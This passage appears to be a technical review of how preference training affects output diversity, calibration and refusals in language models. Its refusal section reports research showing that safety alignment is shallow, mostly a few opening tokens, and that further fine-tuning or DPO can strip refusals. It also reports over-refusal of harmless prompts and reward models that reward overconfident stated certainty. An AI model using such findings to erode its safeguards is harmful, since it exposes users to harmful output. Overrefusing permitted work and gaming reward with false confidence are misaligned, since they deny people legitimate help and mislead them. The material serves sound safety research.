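| Reverse KL | 88.1% | 99.9999% |
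| Jensen-Shannon | 95.2% | 99.99997% |
| α-divergence (0.5) | 84.1% | 99.1% |
| Forward KL | 80.9% | 96.5% |
| Chi-squared | 75.1% | 100% |
| Tsallis, α = 0.5 | 78.1% | 98.4% |
| Tsallis, α = 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Soft Preference Learning, γ = 1 | 55% | 80% |

At the same β, the chi-squared penalty is twice as strong as either KL penalty for small departures from the reference, and the Jensen-Shannon penalty is half as strong. When the preference is clear, though, this difference matters less than how quickly each penalty cuts the probability of unlikely responses. Only penalties that cut it more slowly than exponentially leave the minority answer a noticeable share.

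*Beyond Reverse KL* trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH with several penalties, and its measurements agree with this pattern. Accuracy here is how often the trained model ranks the preferred response above the rejected one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
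| α-divergence (0.5) | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Jensen-Shannon behaves almost like reverse KL, which is expected because both have a logarithm near zero. Forward KL gives the most varied text, but its accuracy is close to chance. Some of the extra variety may arise because the model learned less from the preferences.

Calibration error (ECE) rose during training with every penalty tested, though a larger β limited the rise. The paper also proves that fine-tuning can raise the ECE by at most 2√(2KL), where KL is the divergence between the models. Since the ECE can't exceed 1, this bound is uninformative once the divergence reaches 0.125.

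The chi-squared penalty addresses a different problem, overoptimization, in which a model exploits errors in the learned reward. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proves that KL is too weak to prevent this. Suppose the reward model overrates a response with a reference probability of 0.001. At β = 0.1, the penalty for moving all the probability to that response is 0.69 units of reward under KL and 99.9 under chi-squared. The paper's method combines the two penalties, which changes one line of DPO. Because the KL part keeps the logarithm, which falls without bound as a probability approaches zero, the loss still rewards pushing rejected responses down without limit. The method could therefore reduce overoptimization and leave squeezing largely untouched.

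A Tsallis penalty is difficult to apply to whole responses because they are long. A response of 100 tokens can easily have a probability of *e*⁻¹⁰⁰. At α = 2, the entropy is the average of ½(1 − *p*), which is practically ½ for every such response and gives almost no training signal. At α = 0.5, the term being averaged is around *e*⁵⁰, far too large to estimate from samples. Applying the entropy to each next-token distribution avoids both problems, but the penalty then no longer controls the variety of whole responses.

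Researchers disagree about whether the direction of the KL penalty is the main problem. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that reverse KL makes models settle on one solution, and cites earlier work showing that an entropy bonus alone doesn't prevent this. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also consider the choice of divergence a neglected way to preserve variety in reinforcement learning. But *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the target distribution is usually concentrated under either direction when the penalty is weak or when correct answers earn equal rewards.

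The general formula supports GX-Chen and colleagues in the case of equal rewards. The ratio of new to old probability depends only on the reward, so two responses with equal rewards keep their original proportions under any of these divergences. If one was a thousand times as likely as the other before training, it still is afterward. The remedy from GX-Chen and colleagues changes the target and works with either direction of KL.

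### How much of the concentration is in the objective?

When a model is trained on human preferences with a β of 0.1 or less, the objective explains nearly all of the concentration on the majority's answer. The optimal policy gives almost all the probability to an answer that 80% of people prefer, and successful training would lead to this policy with any output function that can represent it. Replacing the softmax over tokens would therefore reduce the concentration only by keeping the model from reaching that policy.

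The objective doesn't explain why preferred responses become less likely. The ideal policy raises the probability of any response whose reward is high enough relative to the alternatives, which should include most preferred responses. The fall of 11.90 under DPO, and much of the fall in unrelated responses, must therefore come from how training proceeds. The gate's results fit this explanation, since it removed the fall in preferred responses and about 95% of the fall in unrelated ones, though partly by reaching a smaller margin.

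On tasks where correct responses earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the ideal policy moves probability from wrong to correct responses but keeps the proportions among the correct ones. Any further narrowing comes from training or from the model's limits. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) emphasizes the model's limits. Next-token models often can't represent the reference distribution restricted to correct responses, so with a small β the optimizer moves toward policies it can reach, which put almost all the probability on one response. The paper offers this as a qualitative prediction.

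Training can also narrow the choice without any such limit. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) studies a softmax over outcomes trained only for expected reward. Each logit rises at a rate equal to the outcome's probability times its advantage, so the likelier of two equally good outcomes increases its lead. Suppose two correct answers start at 30% and 20% and a wrong one at 50%. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1.3%, the correct ones are at 80.2% and 18.5%, and the split between them has gone from 60:40 to 81:19.

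Under sparsemax, the same calculation gives both correct answers equal gains. They reach 55% and 45% when the wrong answer drops to zero, and training stops there. So the softmax contributes to this kind of narrowing, at least when logits can move freely. But Sinha and colleagues remove the narrowing while keeping the softmax, by dividing each reward by the outcome's probability. With equal rewards, the two correct answers then settle at 50% each.

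In a test on a grid with four equally good regions, standard GRPO settled on one, while the corrected version covered all four and reduced the distance to the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. The method estimates probabilities by counting repeated outcomes among the samples, which suits short final answers. In open-ended writing, the sampled responses are usually all different, so every count would be one and the correction would have no effect.

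A KL penalty changes where training ends but may not prevent narrowing along the way. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, construct a case where the best response starts with a probability of at least one sixth. With a softmax and exact gradients, its probability falls to almost zero while the average reward keeps rising, and recovery can take exponentially many steps. The penalty can't prevent this because it has to be weak enough to let the model improve. Their remedy keeps the softmax and periodically resets the reference model to the latest version, which allows a stronger penalty at each stage.

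One could separate the two sources directly by drawing many responses from the reference model, weighting each by *e* to the power *r*/β, and measuring how varied the weighted set is. This estimates the variety of the ideal policy's responses. If the trained model's responses are less varied, the difference comes from training or from the model's limits. At very small β, a few responses would carry most of the weight, so the test would work best at moderate values.

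## How does alignment change calibration, and can the normalization restore it?

A model that puts most of its probability on one answer is still well calibrated if that answer is right as often as the probability implies. Alignment fine-tuning often raises confidence much more than accuracy, which increases the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the two. The best-documented ways to recalibrate aligned models keep the softmax and change either the scale of the logits or the training signal.

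### Which training stage does the damage?

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. Before alignment, the largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when they saw lettered options and only had to pick a letter. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse. After RLHF, the same models looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing their logits by 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests.

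OpenAI's 2023 technical report for GPT-4 made the problem widely known by documenting how RLHF affected the model's calibration. Few developers have published similar results since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports for nine newer model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Most of the detailed evidence therefore comes from smaller open models.

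Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, looked at each training stage separately. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on instructions for three epochs and measured ECE on ordinary text, on factual names in Wikipedia articles, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Instruction tuning generally worsened calibration, and more epochs usually worsened it further. Alpaca, a dataset generated by a GPT model, did more harm than OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. Zhu and colleagues suspect this is because Alpaca's examples are too similar to one another. Reinforcement learning on the Alpaca-tuned model caused no significant further damage.

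That last result may not hold for heavier training. The reinforcement learning stage used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Zhu and colleagues found that LoRA also protected calibration during instruction tuning, where later epochs often changed the ECE by only about 0.001. The ECE did rise during preference training in Slocum and colleagues' experiments and in *Beyond Reverse KL*. SFT can damage calibration by itself, and preference optimization can add to the damage.

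### What can one temperature repair?

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number *T*, which developers choose using held-out questions. With two possible answers, a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a logit gap of 2.2. At *T* = 2.5, the gap shrinks to 0.88 and the confidence to 0.71. A confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.86. The answers keep the same order, so accuracy doesn't change.

Temperature scaling undoes the effect of alignment exactly if alignment has multiplied all the logit gaps by the same factor. The ideal RLHF policy adds *r*/β, the reward divided by the KL weight, to each answer's reference log-probability. If the reward gap between any two answers is always *c* times the gap between their reference log-probabilities, this policy multiplies every gap by 1 + *c*/β, and a temperature of 1 + *c*/β undoes this. A temperature of 2.5 corresponds to *c* = 1.5β.

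Real rewards may not follow that pattern. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix. For example, if people favour a popular misconception when they judge answers, training may make it more probable than the correct answer. Raising the temperature makes the model less confident in the misconception, but the misconception remains the most probable answer.

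A single temperature also can't correct calibration errors that differ by topic. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of law and physics questions, all with a confidence of 0.9, and gets 70% of the law questions and 90% of the physics questions right. A temperature of about 1.6 lowers its confidence to 0.8 on every question. The overall accuracy is also 0.8, so the ECE across both subjects is zero. But the model is still overconfident by 0.1 in law and is now underconfident by 0.1 in physics.

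A temperature chosen for answer letters may also be unsuitable for generating text. Suppose a token has a probability of 99% in a vocabulary of 128,000, and the remaining 1% is spread evenly over the other tokens. At a temperature of 2.5, the token's probability falls to about 0.5%, because each of the many other tokens gains a little. Developers can use the adjusted probabilities to judge how far to trust an answer and still generate the answer at the usual temperature.

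### Fine-tuning on correct answers

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, compared temperature scaling with further fine-tuning on four open models. They chose poorly calibrated models, so their starting figures don't describe a typical aligned model. The official Llama-3.1-8B, for example, was decently calibrated in their tests. They trained on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and two other benchmarks, and tested on 2,000 more from the same sources. They computed confidence by dividing the probability of the chosen letter by the total probability of all the answer letters.

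Their main method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), trains the aligned model to predict the letter of the correct answer. The reported version uses only ordinary cross-entropy, because adding an explicit calibration term gave similar results. A second method, RCFT, also trains on the text of the questions, which raises accuracy further. It includes a calibration term that groups questions by confidence and penalizes the difference between each group's confidence and accuracy. The table gives the ECE in percent.

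| Model | After alignment | Label smoothing | Temperature scaling | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tulu) | 19.53 | 18.98 | 11.26 | 2.39 | 8.97 |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.22 | 12.21 | 5.98 | 3.79 | 4.74 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15.55 | 10.10 | 6.65 | 5.44 | 9.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.10 | 18.74 | 8.02 | 6.51 | 9.79 |

CFT raised accuracy by one to four percentage points and left the models' scores on chat benchmarks roughly unchanged. RCFT raised Llama's accuracy from 62% to 83%, but with somewhat worse calibration. Three of the four models had gone through DPO. Xiao and colleagues label the fourth, Vicuna, as an RLHF model, but they describe its training as fine-tuning on about 125,000 shared conversations. If Vicuna had no preference training, its 14.22% is further evidence that SFT can harm calibration.

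Whether CFT beats temperature scaling depends on the questions and the metric. On science questions from a benchmark that neither method had used, CFT had a much lower ECE for OLMo (2.25% against 11.60%) and Mistral (4.24% against 9.91%), while temperature scaling was slightly better for the other two models. Xiao and colleagues also report a classwise ECE, which covers the probability of every option, not just the chosen one. By that measure, temperature scaling beat CFT for all four models on the original mix of questions.

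The plain cross-entropy loss can restore calibration because its gradient moves the model's confidence toward its accuracy. For the answer that the model ranks first, the gradient with respect to its logit is *p* − 1 if the answer is right and *p* if it is wrong, where *p* is the model's confidence in that answer. Averaged over all questions with the same confidence, the gradient is confidence minus accuracy, which is zero when the two match. If a model answers with a confidence of 0.95 and is right 75% of the time, the average gradient is 0.20, so training lowers the top logit.

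Sparsemax and entmax would restore calibration in much the same way, because their matching Fenchel-Young losses also have prediction minus target as the gradient. DPO's gradient depends instead on how far the preferred response already leads the rejected one, relative to the reference model, so DPO can keep raising the model's confidence beyond its accuracy. This difference suggests that the loss matters more for calibration than the softmax does. However, matching predictions to targets calibrates the model only on questions like those in training, and a model that memorizes its training answers can become fully confident on them without becoming more accurate elsewhere.

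Xiao and colleagues attribute aligned models' overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a model favours the preferred response more strongly than people do. They argue that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is correct. Their experiments test fixes and don't isolate preference collapse as the cause, but the explanation fits the way a small β exaggerates majority preferences.

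Xiao and colleagues also propose a theory of which models can regain calibration without losing accuracy. They call a model "calibratable" if it is less accurate than the most accurate model that is still perfectly calibrated. According to them, preference-optimized models usually fall below this limit, while the extra training in RCFT moves them above it, where they are no longer calibratable.

That threshold isn't a general limit on calibration as the ECE measures it. The RCFT version of Llama answers 83% of the questions correctly. If it assigned a confidence of 0.83 to every chosen answer, its ECE would be about zero and none of its answers would change. A constant confidence would be of little use, though, because it wouldn't help a user decide which answers to doubt. The theory is better read as describing what a given architecture and training method can reach, and Xiao and colleagues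 leave open how to find the threshold.

### Confidence stated in words

Chatbot users normally see the model's text, not its token probabilities. A model can have well-calibrated probabilities and still express too much certainty in words, or the reverse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore want evaluators to always specify which kind of confidence they measure. They also cite 2026 work in which instruction-tuned models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own output than when it came from the user.

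In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering. They compared a Llama-3-8B model before and after reinforcement learning, and a Tulu-2-7B model before and after DPO. Before this training, the SFT models used a wide range of ratings, but afterward they mostly gave ratings near the top.

To find the cause, they added random confidence ratings to the responses in a benchmark for reward models. The reward models consistently scored a response higher with a rating of 7 to 10 than the same response with a rating of 0 to 3. This held even for responses that the benchmark marks as the worse choice, so a model trained against these scores learns to sound certain.

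Leng and colleagues tried two remedies in reinforcement learning. The first retrains the reward model to favour high ratings on good responses and low ratings on bad ones. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here *r̂* is the score of the response without its rating, *r̄* is a running average of recent scores, and *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average is 1 and a response scores 2, a stated confidence of 0.9 raises its reward to 2.8 and one of 0.1 lowers it to 1.2. Both remedies reduced the ECE on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, for instance, the first lowered Llama's ECE by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. A version for DPO also reduced the ECE.

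The second remedy is still flawed because its adjustment is linear in *s*. A model that predicts an above-average score gets the most reward by stating full confidence, even if the predicted score is only slightly above average. The formula therefore rewards getting the direction right rather than stating the true probability.

The output normalization has little influence on this kind of overconfidence, because the reward model scores the finished text and would give a higher score to a rating of 9 whichever normalization had produced it. Raising the temperature would make the stated ratings more random, but not more accurate.

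### Proper scoring rules and exact zeros

A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score for reporting the true probability. Two examples are log loss, which is −log of the probability given to the actual outcome, and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. The table shows the expected penalties when an answer has a 70% chance of being right.

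| Reported confidence | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.30 |

The last row shows a practical problem with sparse outputs. If a model gives even one correct answer zero probability, its average log loss is infinite. The Brier score and the ECE stay finite, so they can compare sparse models with softmax models. But the ECE isn't a proper scoring rule, as the constant-confidence example shows. Xiao and colleagues also saw this in training, when a model trained with only their calibration term drifted toward random guessing, with an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%.

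Fenchel-Young losses are also proper in the ideal case, but they differ in how heavily they penalize mistakes about rare outcomes. Suppose a token has a true probability of 0.001. If a sparsemax model assigns it zero and gives the extra 0.001 to the top token, the expected loss may rise by as little as 0.000001. Under cross-entropy, lowering the token's probability to one in a million would raise the expected loss by about 0.006, nearly 6,000 times as much, and lowering it to zero would make the expected loss infinite.

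Pu and colleagues trace this to the regularizer. For the softmax, the loss equals a measure of distance between the true and predicted probabilities. For sparsemax and entmax, the loss is only an upper bound on the corresponding distance, which for sparsemax is half the squared difference. The sparse losses still preserve the ranking, but they put less weight on reproducing small nonzero probabilities. This hardly matters for the ECE of a multiple-choice answer, but it could matter for rare actions by AI agents. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that standard calibration measures miss such actions.

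### Are models with sparse outputs better calibrated?

Temperature scaling, CFT and the changes to the reward have all been tested on preference-optimized language models. The evidence on sparse outputs comes from translation systems and classifiers trained only on correct answers, so any claim that sparse outputs would restore an aligned model's calibration is an inference.

In *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*, Peters and Martins (2021) trained translation models with softmax and with 1.5-entmax on six language pairs. They also tried label smoothing, which takes a share ε of the target probability from the correct token and spreads it evenly over the whole vocabulary. Averaging their results over the six pairs gives the following ECE values.

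| Output function | No smoothing | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.167 | 0.159 | 0.099 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.135 | 0.129 | 0.085 |

Without smoothing, entmax had lower ECE than softmax on all six pairs, so exact zeros don't necessarily make a model more overconfident. But smoothing improved softmax's calibration about twice as much as switching to entmax did, and with strong smoothing the two functions were nearly tied on half of the pairs. The models also necessarily used different losses, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the normalization.

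The ECE in this test uses only the most likely token at each position, so it can miss problems with less likely tokens. Peters and Martins checked how often a model gave a higher probability to an empty translation than to the one its search had found. For softmax models, this happened on 4% to 23% of sentences without smoothing and on 22% to 54% with ε = 0.1, even though the ECE had improved. For entmax models without smoothing, it happened on less than 1%. Smoothing lowers confidence in the top token by making implausible tokens more likely, and over a whole sentence those small increases can favour an empty translation.

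Ordinary label smoothing doesn't work with sparse outputs because it in effect adds a KL divergence between the uniform distribution and the model's distribution, which is infinite whenever the model gives any token zero probability. Peters and Martins instead put the smoothed target directly into the Fenchel-Young loss, so the gradient is the prediction minus the smoothed target, which is always finite.

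If token 1 is correct in the four-token example and ε is 0.1, the target becomes 0.925 for token 1 and 0.025 for each of the others. With sparsemax probabilities of 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, the gradient is (−0.175, 0.225, −0.025, −0.025). Training now raises the logits of tokens 3 and 4, which the unsmoothed loss would leave unchanged. A perfect fit would give every token a positive probability, but with ε = 0.1, the trained entmax models gave nonzero probability to only between 0.8% and 8.7% of the vocabulary on average. Smoothing would therefore not reliably prevent the zeros that break the DPO loss.

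### Label smoothing in larger language models

In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) used SFT with the ordinary softmax to train base models on three instruction datasets, both without label smoothing and with a smoothing rate of 0.1. The table gives the ECE on MMLU without and then with smoothing.

| Model | Alpaca | Tulu3 | OpenHermes |
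|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.071 → 0.014 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.038 → 0.016 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.343 → 0.125 | 0.341 → 0.020 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Accuracy changed by about one percentage point at most. None of these models went through preference optimization afterward, so it is unclear whether the improvement would persist after DPO or RLHF.

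Label smoothing did much less in Xiao and colleagues' comparison, where the models had already been aligned. It reduced the ECE of the Tulu version of Llama only from 19.53% to 18.98%, while CFT reduced it to 2.39%. The gap is surprisingly large, given that CFT uses cross-entropy and smoothing changes only the target, and only slightly. Training details may explain more of the difference than smoothing does. Still, preventing overconfidence during SFT could well be easier than removing it later.

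Huang and colleagues also noticed that smoothing helped less in small models with large vocabularies. In the LLaMA3 family, the benefit shrank from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 3-billion and 1-billion ones. They explain this with a limit on how peaked the distribution can be. If the entries of the hidden state and the size of the unembedding matrix are bounded, the vector of logits has a length of at most ρ√*D*, where *D* is the hidden size and ρ depends on the two bounds. The most peaked distribution raises one logit and lowers all the others equally. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, the top probability is then at most about

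$$\frac{1}{1+(V-1)\,e^{-\rho\sqrt{D}}}$$

The top token needs a logit lead of 12.6 to reach a probability of 0.9 with a vocabulary of 32,000, and a lead of 14.0 with a vocabulary of 128,000. A model that can't produce a lead that large can't become very confident, so there is no overconfidence for smoothing to correct.

The limit is mathematically sound, but it doesn't explain these measurements well. Gemma2-2B has a hidden size of 2,304 and a vocabulary of 256,000, so it should be among the models least prone to overconfidence, yet without smoothing it had by far the highest ECE. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model's cap on the logits. But a cap makes large logit leads harder to reach, which by their theorem should reduce extreme confidence. Vocabulary size also matters little when a test compares only four answer letters, because a logit lead of 3.3 over each of the other three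 is enough for a confidence of 0.9.

Sparsemax would change this limit considerably, since it reaches complete certainty at a lead of 1, whatever the size of the vocabulary. A small model that can't be very confident with softmax could therefore be completely confident with sparsemax.

### Changing the function after alignment

Developers could also keep the aligned model's weights and compute its answer probabilities with a sparse function such as sparsemax instead of softmax. Unless they also adjusted the temperature, this would usually make overconfidence worse, since sparsemax turns a 90% to 10% split under softmax into 100% to 0%.

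The comparison is closer when each normalization has a suitable temperature. Suppose alignment has multiplied every logit gap by 2.5, the case in which temperature scaling works perfectly for the softmax. The table shows the confidence for three two-option questions, with temperatures of 2.5 for the softmax, 3.9 for 1.5-entmax and 5.8 for sparsemax, chosen so that each gives the correct confidence on the middle question.

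| True chance of being right | Aligned model, softmax | Softmax, adjusted | 1.5-entmax, adjusted | Sparsemax, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 1.00 |

The temperature accounts for most of the restored calibration. The sparse functions do nearly as well on the first two questions but overstate the chance of being right on the third. If alignment had distorted the logits in another way, a different function might fit better, and testing on held-out questions would show which one. But like a temperature, any of these functions would still rank a wrong answer first if alignment had put it first.

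### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Sparse outputs can also express uncertainty through the set of answers with nonzero probability, where a larger set indicates more doubt. *Sparse Activations as Conformal Predictors* (Campos, Cálem et al., 2025) shows how to choose the temperature so that this set contains the correct answer with a chosen average frequency. The method is a form of conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to turn a model's scores into sets with guaranteed coverage.

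For sparsemax, the method scores each possible answer by adding up the gaps between its logit and each higher-ranked logit. In the four-token example, with logits 2, 1.5, 0.5 and −1, the scores are 0, 0.5, 2.5 and 7. At temperature *T*, sparsemax gives an answer nonzero probability exactly when its score is below *T*, so the set contains the first two tokens at the normal temperature of 1 and the first three at a temperature of 3.

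To set the temperature, developers compute the score of the correct answer on each labelled example. With 999 examples and a target of 90%, they sort the scores and use the 900th smallest as the temperature. On new questions, the set contains the correct answer at least 90% of the time on average, if the questions come from the same source as the examples. The guarantee doesn't require the model to be well calibrated. If an aligned model is often confidently wrong, its correct answers get high scores, so the temperature rises and the sets grow.

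Campos and colleagues derive a version for the softmax that has the same guarantee and includes every answer whose probability is at least a certain fraction of the top answer's. The guarantee comes from the labelled examples, and the normalization affects only how large the sets are and how they vary between questions.

They tested the method on three image datasets and one collection of newsgroup posts, and coverage was close to the target on all four. Sparsemax generally produced the largest sets. On ImageNet, with 1,000 possible labels and a coverage target of 99%, more than 99% of its sets contained at least 11 labels, compared with about a quarter of the sets from the softmax version.

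Average coverage can also hide low coverage on hard inputs. On ImageNet, with a 90% coverage target, sparsemax sets with one label contained the correct label 94.2% of the time, but sets with four to six labels contained it only 61.8% of the time. Softmax sets of that size contained it 76.7% of the time. An aligned language model could likewise meet its average target on multiple-choice questions but fall short on the hard ones, where users most need a warning.

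## How does the output layer affect refusals?

The first few words of a model's response to a harmful request usually determine whether it refuses. After an opening such as "I cannot", the model is very likely to complete the refusal. Refusal rates therefore depend on the token probabilities at those first few positions, and both parts of the output layer, the unembedding matrix and the normalization, help set these probabilities.

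### Safety training mostly changes the opening

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their pretrained versions. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers and computed the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token distributions at each token of the answer. The divergence was far larger over the first few tokens than later. When given the instructions alone, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the aligned Gemma model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

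The pretrained models could already continue a refusal. When Qi and colleagues made the pretrained Llama model begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making such an opening likely.

Later studies also found that refusals tend to begin with the same words. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 harmful requests. Every refusal began with "I", and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill". Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to 1,000 harmful prompts started with "I cannot provide information". For harmless prompts, the most common five-word opening appeared in only about 1% of responses.

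Changing only the unembedding matrix, a model's last linear layer, can produce the opening words of a refusal. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) trained this layer of the pretrained Llama-2-7B to imitate the chat version and froze the rest. Unsafe behaviour on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 66% to zero, the same as in the chat model. The KL divergence from the chat model fell almost to zero over roughly the first ten tokens, but a gap remained at later positions. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose only from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the chat model. Ordinary alignment training also updates the other layers, so it may produce refusals through changes there instead.

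### Why later tokens change less

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace the concentration of training's effect on a refusal's first tokens partly to the softmax. Once a refusal has begun, a pretrained model assigns a high probability to its continuation, and the softmax Jacobian is close to zero wherever one token is nearly certain. In SFT, the gradient on a refusal token's logit is −0.99 when the token's probability is 0.01, but only −0.01 when it is 0.99.

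Their proof assumes the model is nearly certain of the next token, which real models don't reach. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose steeply after the first positions but levelled off at around 0.5. About half of the gradient remains, so the softmax can explain only part of the pattern. Qi and colleagues also point to the training data, since people who write example refusals refuse from the first word. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces anything else for the reward model to score.

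Sparsemax would probably strengthen the concentration, because its matching loss stops training a refusal token once that token's logit is at least 1 higher than every other token's.

The wording of the example refusals also affects the size of the gradient at the output layer. For four harmful prompts, Zhang and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the unembedding matrix of Llama-3-8B. Its norm was 58.6 when the target was one fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed string and 7.3 for responses written for each prompt. Under the softmax, the prediction error at a single position has a norm of at most √2, so low token probabilities alone are unlikely to explain an eightfold difference. Errors from short, identical targets also add up, while those from long, varied responses partly cancel.

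Zhang and colleagues argue that such stock refusals are easy to learn and easy to overwrite. They trained Mistral-7B on either stock or varied refusals, then fine-tuned it further. Training on varied refusals helped, but the model still lost most of its safety during the further fine-tuning. Its harmful answers rose from 11% to 70%, compared with a rise from 24% to 87% for the model trained on stock refusals.

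Other methods keep the softmax but spread the change over more positions. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and their divergence from the base model stays high across positions on safety prompts but low on general ones. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) adjusts responses during generation instead of changing the weights. The divergence grew at the first, middle and last positions, and words such as "cannot" and "illegal" appeared throughout the response.

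*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the model assess the user's intent and state a decision before it replies. Reinforcement learning then changed the distribution throughout the assessment, most near the decision, and hardly at all late in the reply. In one version of the method, it raised the share of safe responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in multi-turn conversations from 66.3% to 90.4%. But refusals of harmless prompts also rose, from 8.0% to 20.4% on one benchmark and from 33.8% to 54.4% on another, so spreading the change over more tokens doesn't by itself prevent over-refusal.

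### How DPO can remove refusals

Because a model's refusals resemble one another, a preference pair can easily consist of two refusals. Razin and colleagues found that training on such pairs can make a model refuse less. They had two aligned models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each write two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labelled the responses, and refusals were preferred over compliance. When both responses had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one.

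DPO training meant only to teach refusal instead lowered the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8% and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on prompts outside the training set. For more than 70% of the prompts, both the preferred and the rejected responses were refusals. Squeezing is probably not the main cause, because it is strongest for unlikely tokens and the models had written the rejected responses themselves.

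In single-token experiments, Razin and colleagues found that training a model to prefer one answer can raise the probability of the opposite answer. They asked models whether they agreed with a statement and trained them to prefer one reply to another. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" raised the probability of "No" and "Never". When the two tokens were opposites, such as "Yes" and "No", the probability mostly went to other spellings of the preferred answer. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

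DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, so any component they share cancels. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, so the difference between their unembeddings may not encode negation.

Suppose the unembeddings are (1, 0) for "No", (1, 1) for "Never" and (−1, −1) for "Yes". The first number stands for negation and the second for some other feature. Subtracting the unembedding of "Never" from that of "No" gives (0, −1), so training lowers the second number of the hidden state.

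| Hidden state | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1), before training | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| (2, −2) | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| (2, −5) | 0.268 | 0.002 | 0.730 |

The preferred answer, "No", gains probability at first and then loses it to its opposite, "Yes". The DPO loss falls throughout because "No" keeps becoming more likely relative to "Never".

For single-token responses, Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token's log-probability falls faster the larger this quantity is:

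$$w_+ \cdot w_- + \sum_{z} p_z\; w_z \cdot (w_+ - w_-)$$

Here *w*₊ and *w*₋ are the unembeddings of the preferred and rejected tokens, and the sum covers all other tokens *z*. The first term measures how similar the two tokens are. The second measures how strongly the other tokens, weighted by probability, point in the direction of training. In the example, the quantity grows from 1.04 to 1.73 as "Yes" becomes more likely, so the displacement reinforces itself.

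### Which preference pairs cause the damage?

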